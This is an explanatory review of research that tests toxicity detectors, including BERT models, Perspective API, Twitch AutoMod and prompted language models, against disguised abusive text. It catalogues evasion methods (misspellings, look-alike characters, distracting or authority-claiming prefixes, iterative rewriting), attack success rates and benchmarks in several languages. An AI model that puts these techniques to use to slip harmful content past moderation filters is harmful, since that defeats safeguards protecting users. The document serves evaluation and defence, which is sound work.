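# Testing toxicity detectors against disguises that keep changing

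## What is a toxicity detector, and how is text disguised from it?

A toxicity detector is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. It labels or scores text as toxic (hateful, abusive or insulting) or not toxic. Publishers, forums and social networks use them because they receive more comments than human moderators can read. Developers of language models also use them to filter training text and to grade the finished models' output.

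People who want to post abuse can alter their text so that a filter misses it but other readers still understand it. Writing "id10t" for "idiot" is a mild example. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. Text with a perturbation is called disguised text, and text without one is called clean text. Operators can retrain a detector on the disguises they know about, but users then come up with others. A useful test therefore has to check whether the detector catches disguises that were not in its training data and whether it still catches the old ones after an update.

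### From text to label

Most detectors take in one piece of text, without the conversation around it, and output a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector labels any text that scores above it "toxic". The default threshold in the comment software Talk is 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to reword it. If the new version scores below 0.8, Talk posts it; if not, it goes to a moderator. A disguise therefore only has to lower an insult's score slightly, say from 0.85 to 0.75, to get it posted.

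*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study one widely used detector. It argues that the detector's score does not correspond to how severe a comment is or to the share of people who would object to it. It also finds that researchers choose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them, so two tests of the same detector on the same disguised text can report different drops in performance.

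The labels are also less reliable than they look. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation, which depends heavily on the reader's judgment. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. So some of the errors a test counts against a detector are on comments that people themselves disagree about.

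Most detectors in use are fine-tuned encoders, commercial services or prompted language models, though these categories overlap because a commercial service may well run an encoder.

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. BERT, which Google trained on a large body of unlabelled text and released in 2018, is the standard choice in this literature. To turn BERT into a detector, researchers add a small classification layer and fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on comments that people have labelled. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2019) uses a single added layer. Outside researchers who want a ready-made detector of this kind most often download one from Detoxify, an open-source family.

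A customer of a commercial moderation service sends it text over the internet and gets scores back. The best known service is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen categories. The owner of such a service can change the model without notice, so a published test result may not hold for long after the test. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

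A prompted language model gets its definition of toxicity from a written policy in the prompt, which also contains the text to judge. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are models built for this. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model, but the wording of the prompt is part of the detector, so a test is hard to repeat unless the prompt is published.

### Why one changed character matters

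BERT and most large language models process text in pieces rather than letter by letter. A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the network has a learned list of numbers, called a vector, for each piece. BERT's tokenizer looks for the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, cuts there, and repeats the search on the remainder. Common words usually stay whole, but misspelled ones are split up. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), "natuee", a misspelling of *nature*, becomes "nat", "ue" and "e".

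Now apply the same rule to "idiot" and "id10t". Suppose the vocabulary contains "idiot" as a single piece and does not contain "id10t".

- "idiot" → idiot
- "id10t" → id + 10 + t

The exact split depends on the vocabulary, but the effect is much the same. During training, the network learned to associate the piece "idiot" with the toxic label, but the input now contains three fragments instead, which mostly occur in harmless text. If the tokenizer has no piece for some part of the word, even a single symbol, it replaces the entire word with a marker for "unknown", as Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains.

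Newer language models have larger vocabularies, but a typo can still split a word into fragments. The experiments in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) included typos in words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole. Deleting one letter from "development" split it into "de", "vel" and "oment", and swapping two letters split it into four pieces. Such splits make errors more likely, though a large model may still infer the intended word from the fragments and the context.

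How much a typo lowers a model's accuracy depends on which word it changes. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested BERT on sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text. It fell to 91.7% with one typo in the word that mattered least to the prediction, about 86% with one in a random word, and 69.0% with one in the word that mattered most. Although the test measured sentiment rather than toxicity, the last figure is the relevant one because a person disguising an insult will naturally alter the insulting word.

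This weakness may also be hard to remove by training. Kurita and colleagues point out that small changes in spelling cause large and unpredictable changes in the vectors. A person sees swapping two letters as the same operation in any word, but it produces unrelated sets of fragments in different words. Examples of swapped letters may therefore contain no common pattern for a detector to learn.

One response is to drop the vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that reads raw bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. At each position, the model scores block sizes from one to four bytes and blends the blocks in proportion to those scores, so it learns its own way of grouping characters. They report that it matched or beat strong subword models on obfuscated text. However, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in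 *ContiGuard*, found that Perspective's average accuracy was about 26% lower, in relative terms, on disguised comments than on ordinary ones. They had chosen the disguised comments because these had already got past a detector, so the figure probably overstates the loss on everyday traffic.

### Perturbations of characters, words and sentences

Kang and colleagues sort perturbations by the size of the unit of text they change. Their dataset, DynEscape, consists of nine types, which cover most of the perturbations other researchers test.

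| Level | Perturbation type | What changes | Mild example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Insert | A symbol goes into the word | idi+ot |
| Character | Remove | A letter drops out | idot |
| Character | Repeat | A letter occurs twice | iddiot |
| Character | Swap | Two letters trade places | idoit |
| Character | Look-alike (homoglyph) | A similar-looking character replaces a letter | id10t |
| Word or phrase | Mask | A symbol covers part of the word | i*iot |
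| Word or phrase | Abbreviate | Initials or slang replace the phrase | "bite me" → BTM |
| Sentence | Distract | Unrelated harmless words stand before the text | "apple earth", then the text |
| Sentence | Authority | A respectable self-introduction stands before the text | "I am a scientist", then the text |

The boundaries are partly convention. Masking also changes characters, and other researchers class it as a character-level change. It is more useful to distinguish the levels by how they cause errors. Character changes and masking break up the telltale word. An abbreviation replaces it with a string that may have been rare in the training data. Sentence-level perturbations leave every insulting word unchanged and surround it with other text, which dilutes the signal. A spelling corrector could in principle undo "idoit", but it would find nothing to correct in these sentences.

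A change counts as a perturbation only if human readers still understand the text, so researchers need to check that they do. Kurita and colleagues collected 800 ratings from ten people on 200 comments, each in a clean and a disguised version, and found no statistically significant difference in how toxic the two versions seemed. A sample this small can rule out a large loss of meaning but not a slight one.

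### Disguise is not the same as language change

Language also changes when nobody is trying to hide anything. New insults appear, old words take on hostile meanings, and people make typos. Detectors lose accuracy on this text too, and it is easy to confuse results about these changes with results about deliberate disguise.

A writer disguises a known word by altering it to get past a filter that is or might be there. Because the original word is known, a researcher can score the same comment with and without the disguise and attribute the difference to the disguise. A newly coined insult has no original to compare against. A word that has taken on a new meaning keeps its old spelling, so restoring the spelling doesn't help, and the detector needs new labelled examples. Kurita and colleagues point out that people wrote the comments in the standard datasets without a toxicity filter to get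 past, so the misspellings in them are mostly ordinary mistakes and slang. A good score on those comments is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle deliberate evasion.

In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) treat new slurs and intentional misspellings as parts of one evolving problem. They report that an older detector's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on newer social media posts. But the newer posts may differ from the older ones in disguise, vocabulary, topics and how the researchers collected them, and the two percentages do not separate these causes.

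Some cases are borderline. For instance, users write "ducking" in place of a common swear word, disguising it with a correctly spelled ordinary word. If enough people adopt a disguise, it may also become slang that they keep using after the filter is gone.

### Measuring a detector's errors

An invented example introduces the measures that the tests use. A detector processes 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. That share is close to the 9.5% in the Wikipedia comments that Kurita and colleagues used. Somebody then disguises the toxic comments, and the detector processes the whole set again.

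| Comments | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 toxic, clean | 80 | 20 |
| The same 100 toxic, disguised | 40 | 60 |
| 900 non-toxic (unchanged) | 40 | 860 |

**Precision** is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. On clean text it is 80 / (80 + 40) = 0.67.

**Recall** is the share of toxic comments that the detector flags, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. Disguising toxic comments affects this measure most directly.

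**F1** combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.73.

**Macro F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for the toxic and non-toxic classes. The non-toxic F1 is 0.97, so macro F1 is 0.85.

**Accuracy** is the share of all comments with the right label: (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 0.94.

After the disguise, recall halves to 0.40, F1 falls to 0.44 and macro F1 falls to 0.69. Accuracy falls only from 0.94 to 0.90. A program that never flagged anything would also get 0.90, because 900 of the 1,000 comments are harmless. Accuracy is much easier to interpret when the test set has equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, where guessing gives 0.5.

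All of these depend on the threshold, but **AUC**, the area under the curve that plots recall against the rate of false alarms, does not. It equals the chance that a random toxic text scores above a random non-toxic one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Because AUC ignores the threshold, it can hide the damage an attack does. Kurita and colleagues tested a simple word-based classifier on Wikipedia comments, first clean and then with altered words and added harmless text. AUC fell only from 0.959 to 0.877, but recall at the fixed threshold fell from 0.822 to 0.344. Toxic comments still usually scored above harmless ones, but most now scored too low to be flagged. The figures also imply that precision rose from about 0.54 to 0.69, because the detector flagged fewer comments and so raised fewer false alarms. A rise in precision after an attack therefore doesn't show, on its own,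 that the detector withstood it.

### Static, sequential and time-ordered tests

The same measures answer different questions depending on how a researcher arranges the data.

A **static benchmark** is a fixed test set on which a detector gets a single score, without regard to order or date. It measures how well the current version of the detector handles a particular set of disguises. If the set includes a clean version of each text, it also gives the clearest estimate of how much a perturbation lowers the detector's performance. It cannot show what happens after an update. Once developers have trained on the same kinds of disguise, a high score may only mean that the detector has learned those particular disguises.

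In a **sequential evaluation**, the data arrive in stages. For example, the researcher trains the detector on comments with repeated letters and tests it, then trains it on comments with look-alike characters and tests it on both. This shows whether learning a new disguise makes the detector worse at catching earlier ones, which is called forgetting. Specialists call this setup domain-incremental learning because the labels stay the same and only the kind of input changes. Kang and colleagues built DynEscape for this kind of test. Experimenters choose the order of the stages rather than taking it from history, and a different order can give a different result, so Kang and colleagues ran four orders.

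A **time-ordered evaluation** groups or splits posts by when people wrote them. Typically the researcher trains a detector on posts from before some date and tests it on later ones. This measures how long a detector trained today will remain useful, which an operator is likely to want to know. The test reflects everything that changed between the two periods, including events, vocabulary and the mix of users as well as disguises, so a falling score does not by itself show that users have become better at evasion. To show that, someone would have to mark which of the later posts contain disguised text.

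## Which datasets test detectors on disguised English text?

For static tests, researchers can write disguised English text by hand, collect altered spellings that people have posted online, or have a program damage ordinary posts at random. The source affects how realistic a test is and how easily researchers can tell which disguise caused an error.

### HateCheck's handwritten sentences

In software engineering, a functional test checks one ability of a program with inputs chosen for that purpose. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to hate speech detectors with 29 tests. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and each of these tests covers a different way of expressing hate. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from a sentence in a hateful test.

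Röttger and colleagues decided what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They then wrote sentence templates with a gap for the name of a group, and filled the gap with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five of ten trained annotators checked each of the resulting 3,901 sentences, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. The researchers dropped the remaining sentences and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

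People agree far less about ordinary comments. HateCheck's sentences average nine words and mostly state their hostility openly, so the labels are reliable, but the suite has little of the ambiguity of real conversations. It also tests only for hate speech, which it defines as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one, so "You make me sick" counts as non-hateful when the target is just an individual. A general toxicity detector that flagged this sentence would be marked wrong on HateCheck, even though the sentence fits the detector's broader definition.

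Five of the tests cover altered spelling. Röttger and colleagues ran them on two detectors with the same BERT architecture, which they had fine-tuned on separate collections of 24,783 and 99,996 labelled tweets.

| Spelling test | Mild example | Cases | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | idoit | 133 | 69.9% | 58.6% |
| Missing letters | idot | 140 | 59.3% | 47.9% |
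| Missing spaces between words | youidiot | 141 | 68.1% | 51.1% |
| Added spaces between letters | i d i o t | 173 | 43.9% | 37.6% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | id10t | 173 | 48.0% | 43.9% |

The two detectors had almost the same macro F1 on unseen tweets from their own collections, 70.8 and 70.3, but they differ by 17 percentage points on text with missing spaces. They share the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the training data.

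The detector with the higher scores may not be better at reading disguises, though. All 760 spelling cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% on all five tests. The BERT model trained on the smaller collection flags more sentences overall, including 64% of the harmless ones, against about 52% for the other model. That may explain some of its lead on altered spellings.

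Röttger and colleagues also tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. Weighting the published scores by number of cases gives one figure for all the altered spellings and another for the remaining hateful sentences.

| Sentences | Cases | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, standard spelling | 1,803 | 83.4% | 73.3% | 95.0% | 7.2% |
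| Hateful, altered spelling | 760 | 56.7% | 47.1% | 76.4% | 13.3% |
| Non-hateful | 1,165 | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| All | 3,728 | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Perspective was 76.6% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied widely by type of sentence. It caught nearly all the hate in standard spelling and about three quarters of the hate in altered spelling, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless sentences. SiftNinja did slightly better on altered spellings than on standard ones, but it missed at least 86% of the hate in both, so the difference is little evidence that it resists disguise.

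The drop from 95.0% to 76.4% is only a rough estimate of how much the altered spelling hurt Perspective's performance, since the two sets contain different sentences. An individual test with 140 cases may also use as few as 20 sentence patterns, each repeated for seven groups, so failing on one pattern can lower a detector's score by several points.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness. A detector that handles HateCheck's swapped letters may still fail on other swaps. The scores are also old, because the researchers tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021.

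The test design has stayed useful longer than the scores. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, points out that the best macro F1 on one widely used dataset rose from about 74 to 88 as researchers moved from simple classifiers to BERT. But an operator can't tell from a single average which sentences the detector still gets wrong. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the same test design to ten languages.

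### Altered spellings from real comments

While HateCheck's creators chose which spellings to test themselves, *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected spellings that people had already used. Its method, ANTHRO, searched more than 18 million sentences from nine datasets, chosen because they contained offensive text, and extracted over 600,000 altered spellings.

Le and colleagues' method relies on the observation that a disguised word usually still sounds like the original. It adapts Soundex, an older indexing system that keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Their version treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble. It can also keep more than one letter at the start of a word, which separates words that Soundex would give the same code.

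Sound alone would still match many unrelated words, so ANTHRO also limits how far the spelling may differ. It uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. For a word *w*, the method returns

G(w) = {v : code(v) = code(w) and distance(v, w) ≤ d}

where the code is the sound code and *d* is the limit. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" share a code and are two insertions apart, so a search for "dirty" finds "dirrrty" if *d* is 2 but not if it is 1. A higher limit finds more disguises and also more words that have nothing to do with the original. Le and colleagues used a limit of 1 in their main experiments, which leaves out heavier alterations.

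The collection is good evidence that people write these spellings, but much weaker evidence of why they do. The method does not separate disguises from mistakes, and nobody checked all 600,000 entries by hand. Someone who types "republikan" may be mocking the party, avoiding a filter or spelling badly. Most of the text in the source datasets is not abusive.

To compare ANTHRO with algorithms that invent disguises, Le and colleagues generated altered versions of more than 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million news comments. They found 55.7% of ANTHRO's spellings and 7.1% of those from TextBugger, an algorithm that imitates typos. They found below 0.3% of the spellings from VIPER, which adds accents to letters, and below 0.3% of those from DeepWordBug, which uses look-alike characters. On Reddit, the researchers checked only five offensive words and counted a spelling if at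 least 50 different users had written it. TextBugger did much better on Reddit, where 51.6% of its spellings met that threshold, compared with 82.4% of ANTHRO's.

The news comments were not among the texts ANTHRO had searched, so its high score isn't circular. The score suggests that a benchmark built from machine-made disguises will mostly test spellings that commenters rarely use. But any collection of published comments lacks those that a filter blocked before publication, so a spelling may be rare in the data because people don't use it or because filters already catch it.

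Le and colleagues also showed crowd workers and professional annotators toxic comments next to two disguised versions, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, both of which had fooled BERT. These readers more often chose ANTHRO's version as closer in meaning to the original and more likely to have been written by a person. For example, they found "ign0rant" believable but not "ignorajt". Some said they based their choices on what they had seen on Reddit and YouTube.

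#### How well the detectors held up

Le and colleagues then measured how often disguises changed a detector's decision. They drew 200 texts at a time from each of three datasets, covering toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. For each text, a program tried different spellings of the words that most affected the score until the label changed or the program ran out of options. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct labels that changed.

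They repeated the test, this time removing accents, replacing look-alike characters and correcting misspellings before the text reached the detector. With all three steps, VIPER and DeepWordBug succeeded on less than a fifth of texts. ANTHRO still succeeded on 63% of texts against BERT and 84% against RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, averaged over the three datasets. The spelling corrector lowered ANTHRO's success rate by only 7.5 points, compared with 14.7 for TextBugger. Such correctors learn from lists of common misspellings or from artificial misspellings, and the spellings people invent often match neither.

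RoBERTa probably did worse because it distinguishes capital letters and the BERT model did not. People often use capitals to add an insult to a neutral word, as in "democRATs". The BERT model processes this as the ordinary word "democrats", while RoBERTa receives an unfamiliar string.

The paper's abstract reports higher success rates, 83% for BERT and 91% for RoBERTa, but these come from a combined attack that could also use TextBugger's machine-made spellings, not from human-written disguises alone.

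Perspective did much worse against an attack that searched for effective spellings than against random alterations. On 200 unaltered toxic comments, it scored 0.95. When the researchers altered a quarter of each sentence at random with human-written spellings, the score fell to 0.90, and with half the sentence altered it fell to 0.82. Under the combined attack it was 0.12. Le and colleagues call this measure precision, but all 200 comments were toxic, so every flag would have been correct and precision would have been 1. The figures make more sense as recall. The results for random alterations are more relevant to an operator worried about ordinary users, since few people test dozens of spellings against a score before posting an insult. The 0.12 is closer to what a determined attacker with access to Perspective's scores could achieve.

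Le and colleagues also tried two defences, and which one worked better depended on the attack. A classifier that read only the sound codes of words reduced ANTHRO's success rate to between 2% and 15%, depending on the dataset, while BERT trained on disguised examples from the news comments reduced it only to between 30% and 41%. When the attack could also use TextBugger's spellings, which often change the sound, its success rate against the sound-based classifier was 86% on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying, compared with 72% and 67% against the retrained BERT.

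### From a collection of spellings to a public test set

ANTHRO is a method and a dictionary of spellings, not a fixed set of labelled comments. Le and colleagues offered access to the full dictionary case by case rather than publishing it, because people could use it to attack detectors. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the experiments harder for outsiders to repeat.

*CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database and search tool for human-written disguises, counts any altered text as a perturbation, whereas research on attacks usually counts one only if it fools the target model. A test set made only of successful attacks will show poor performance by construction, at least for the model they fooled. Selecting texts without looking at any detector's output avoids this bias.

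*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025; preprint 2023) provides a public test set of human-written disguises that people have also checked. Ye and colleagues report that these disguises differ in character from those in earlier, algorithm-made datasets, which fits what Le and colleagues had found in news comments.

Ye and colleagues use the set for two kinds of task. In one, a program tries to restore the standard spelling, and in the other, a model has to understand the text while it is still disguised. The first task needs the standard spelling as an answer key, so a researcher could also give a detector both versions of the same sentence. Comparing the results would isolate the effect of spelling better than HateCheck's comparison between different groups of sentences.

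A test that uses only toxic sentences cannot show whether a detector has started flagging harmless typos, and a developer could raise the score just by lowering the threshold. Anyone who uses NoisyHate to compare detectors should therefore also report false alarms, at the same threshold, on harmless comments with similar misspellings.

### Random noise at fixed rates

A program can damage text by an exact amount, which a collection of real comments doesn't allow. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, Abusager and Saquer (2026) did this to 3,000 tweets. They deleted, replaced or inserted characters at rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. They also deleted words, put in abbreviations and substituted slang, at 10%, 20% and 30%. They wanted to compare an ordinary RoBERTa model with RoBERTa-OTA, their version, which adds information about categories of hate.

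| Alteration | RoBERTa, lowest rate | RoBERTa, middle rate | RoBERTa, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters deleted | 92.5% | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Characters replaced | 92.2% | 86.3% | 79.3% |
| Characters inserted | 93.4% | 87.9% | 81.3% |
| Words deleted | 94.2% | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| Abbreviations | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Slang | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

RoBERTa's accuracy on the clean tweets was 97.5%. RoBERTa-OTA was about one point better on clean text and up to 4.2 points better on damaged text, with its largest lead at the highest rate of inserted characters. Testing at fixed rates shows how quickly performance declines, and for character changes the decline gets steeper as the damage increases.

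These results are harder to apply to toxicity detectors, because all the tweets are hateful and the models sort them by target into age, ethnicity, gender, religion and other. A model would score badly if it recognised every damaged tweet as hateful but confused the targets, and it would lose nothing for a tendency to call harmless tweets hateful, since the test contains none. The figures measure how well a model identifies the target of a hateful tweet when the text is noisy, which is related to detecting toxicity but easier in some ways and harder in others.

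The noise also doesn't much resemble deliberate disguise. Tweets in the full dataset average about 147 characters, so a 15% rate changes roughly 22 of them, anywhere in the text. If each character has the same chance of deletion, fewer than half of five-letter words stay intact. A person hiding an insult would more likely change one or two characters in the insult and leave the rest readable. Random noise may miss the insult at low rates and make the whole tweet hard to read at high ones. Abusager and Saquer don't report checking whether people could still understand the altered tweets.

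They take the slang scores as a sign of resilience, but the accuracy is identical at all three rates and differs from the clean score by 0.03 points, or one tweet in 3,000. The simplest explanation is that the program found very few words it could replace with slang, so the "30%" version was nearly the same as the original. Reporting how many tweets each alteration changed would have settled this.

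Another problem is that the clean score may be too high. RoBERTa's accuracy was 95.0% in the main experiment, where the researchers repeatedly trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth. On the 3,000 tweets it was 2.5 points higher, and chance would normally account for less than one point in a sample of that size. The sample may have included tweets that the model had seen in training, which would inflate the clean score and possibly some of the noisy scores.

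### Testing a live service

Experiments on downloaded models don't show what happens on an actual platform, where several filters may work together. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the moderation tool that the streaming site Twitch gives to people who run channels. They set up private channels so that nobody else would see the messages. One program posted comments to the chat, another recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded AutoMod's decisions and the reasons listed for them.

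Shukla and colleagues collected over 107,000 comments from four existing English datasets. Two contain text by ordinary internet users, and two contain text produced for research, one of them by people trying to fool a classifier. The researchers posted around 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, which implies that they sent many comments under more than one setting. With the relevant filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and flagged about 16% of the harmless ones.

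The 22% is an average over four different datasets, on which recall ranged from 6% to 41%, so it depends on the mix of comments. It also mainly reflects performance on undisguised text. Most of the hateful comments that AutoMod missed contained no profanity and implied their hostility. Only a small additional study tested disguises, using 50 sensitive phrases that GPT-4o altered in six ways. AutoMod was unreliable on the altered phrases, but 50 phrases are too few for a precise estimate, and disguises generated by a language model may differ from those users write.

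An audit like this is hard to repeat. Twitch banned the researchers' accounts so often that they had to create 30. Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's log, and the researchers suspect that an earlier filter removed them. They told Twitch about the findings before publication, so the service may have changed since.

### What about current language models?

BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller and older than the language models that a platform could now use as moderators. Shukla and colleagues prompted several language models with Twitch's guidelines and found that they recognised hateful comments better than AutoMod did. That comparison used the ordinary comments, so it didn't measure how well the models recognise disguised ones.

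Recent results in Chinese suggest that disguise is still a problem for newer models. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a program to revise harmful posts for up to twelve rounds. On average, 80.3% of the rewrites got past seven leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while staying recognisably harmful. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models without repeated revision, found that they kept 75.7% of their correct decisions after a change to the written characters. Neither figure carries over directly to English, because Chinese writing allows disguises that an alphabet doesn't, but both are reasons to test current models on sets like HateCheck and NoisyHate before assuming that larger models have solved the problem.

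### The English resources compared

Operators need scores for each perturbation type to see which disguises a detector misses, and the date of each text to see whether users are inventing disguises faster than the detector can learn them.

| Resource | Origin of the disguises | Size and labels | Detectors tested | Separates perturbation types? | Records dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues | Researchers wrote them | 3,728 sentences, hateful or non-hateful; 760 with altered spelling | Two BERT models, Perspective, SiftNinja | Yes, five spelling tests | No |
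| ANTHRO, Le and colleagues | Spellings from 18 million online sentences | Over 600,000 spellings, without toxicity labels | BERT, RoBERTa, Perspective | No, groups them by sound | Not reported |
| Noise test, Abusager and Saquer | A program altered tweets at random | 3,000 tweets, all hateful, labelled by target | RoBERTa, RoBERTa-OTA | Yes, six types at three rates each | Not reported |
| Twitch audit, Shukla and colleagues | GPT-4o altered phrases | Over 107,000 comments, hateful or harmless; 50 phrases for the disguise study | AutoMod | Yes, six types in the disguise study | Only the dates of the test |

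## How are detectors tested on disguised text in other languages?

Researchers have built tests of disguised text for Korean, Chinese and Polish, among other languages. They can't simply translate the English tests, because many disguises depend on how a language is written.

### How the writing system shapes disguises

Korean writers group the letters of their alphabet, Hangeul, into square blocks, one for each syllable. A block contains a consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. Changing one letter gives a different block that may look or sound almost the same. Computers usually store the whole block as one character, so a change that readers barely notice can give a detector an entirely different character. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* that this structure makes Korean especially easy to disguise.

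Chinese has no alphabet, so writers can't drop or swap letters to disguise a word. Instead, they can replace a character with one of the many that share its pronunciation. They can also split a character into its parts, since many consist of simpler characters side by side.

Polish uses the Latin alphabet, so most disguises used in English work in Polish too. It also has nine letters with marks, such as ą and ł, and readers can usually still understand the text when someone leaves the marks off.

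| Language | Change | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | Similar-sounding letters inside a block | 한국인 → 헌쿡인 ("Korean person") |
| Korean | Similar-looking blocks | 멍멍이 → 댕댕이 ("doggy") |
| Chinese | Characters with the same sound | 河南人 → 贺楠仁 ("person from Henan") |
| Chinese | A character split into its parts | 加 → 力口 ("add") |
| Chinese | Look-alike parts from Japanese script | 加 → カロ ("add") |
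| Polish | Letters without their marks | żółw → zolw ("turtle") |

### Korean disguises in combination

For their dataset, KOTOX, Lee and colleagues had experts in Korean linguistics study disguised reviews on sites such as Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com. From these they derived 17 rules in five categories, which a program can apply to any sentence. The people who wrote the reviews were probably hiding criticism from hosts and translation software rather than abuse from a toxicity detector. The rules therefore produce realistic Korean disguises, but not necessarily the ones most common in abuse.

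| Category | Rules | What changes | English equivalent | HateBERT's error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonological | 8 | Letters, while the sound stays similar | crazy cat → krazy kat | 0.27 |
| Iconological | 3 | Letters or blocks, while the shape stays similar | hate speech → h@te sp33ch | 0.29 |
| Transliteration | 3 | The script or language of a word | see you tomorrow → see you mañana | 0.29 |
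| Syntactic | 2 | Spacing and the order of syllables | funny sentence → fnuny sentnece | 0.35 |
| Pragmatic | 1 | Added symbols and emoji | what a fool → what ♡ a «fool» | 0.36 |

The sentences come from an existing dataset of 7,555 pairs, each with a neutral sentence and a toxic version that a language model wrote. Three annotators looked for wrong labels, garbled text and personal information, and all three accepted 5,160 pairs. Removing very short sentences and repeated neutral ones left 2,294 pairs. The program then disguised each pair three times, once with two rules, once with three and once with four, which produced 6,882 disguised pairs.

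The program applied the same rules to the neutral and the toxic sentence. Unlike HateCheck's spelling tests, KOTOX therefore penalises a detector that treats odd spelling as a sign of abuse, because such a detector will also flag the disguised neutral sentences.

The disguised text is still readable. Three native speakers restored 500 of the sentences to standard Korean and scored 82 out of 100 on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share.

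Detectors did much worse than people unless they had trained on the disguises. After training on clean Korean, a multilingual detector based on XLM-R, a relative of BERT, had an F1 of 95.1 on clean sentences and 53.7 on disguised ones. Training on disguised sentences removed most of this weakness, raising its F1 to 89.6 on disguised text and 96.3 on clean text. However, the training and test sentences were disguised with the same 17 rules, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would handle a disguise that follows none of them.

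#### What the error ratios measure

The error ratios in the table are for HateBERT, a version of BERT that its developers trained further on abusive Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on KOTOX and then calculated the share of texts with each kind of change that it mislabelled. The ratio of 0.36 for pragmatic changes means that HateBERT mislabelled 36% of the texts with added symbols or emoji, but the symbols didn't necessarily cause those errors.

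Every disguised text has at least two changes. If the program drew its rules evenly, about three quarters of the texts with added symbols also contain a phonological change. An error on one of these texts counts against both categories, whichever change caused it.

HateBERT is also an English model that makes many mistakes on ordinary Korean. After the same training, its F1 on clean sentences was 77.2, compared with 96.3 for XLM-R, so it probably mislabels more than a fifth of them. A ratio of 0.27 is a small increase over that error rate. The most difficult categories might also be different for a detector that performs better on Korean.

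The ratios suggest that HateBERT had more trouble with texts containing rearranged syllables or added symbols than with texts containing sound changes. The difference between 0.35 and 0.36 is too small to matter, since only around 120 of the 690 test pairs would contain added symbols if the rules were drawn evenly. A cleaner test would apply one rule at a time and compare the detector's decision on each disguised sentence with its decision on the original, which KOTOX already includes.

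### From random replacements to the words that matter

An earlier Chinese benchmark also doesn't show which changes cause the errors. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,582 sentences from a dataset of Chinese online posts, half of them offensive. For the harmless half, the researchers preferred sentences with swear words, so that a detector couldn't rely on those words alone. They made two disguised copies. In one, a program replaced about 30% of the characters in each sentence with others that sound the same. In the other, it replaced words with emoji at the same rate.

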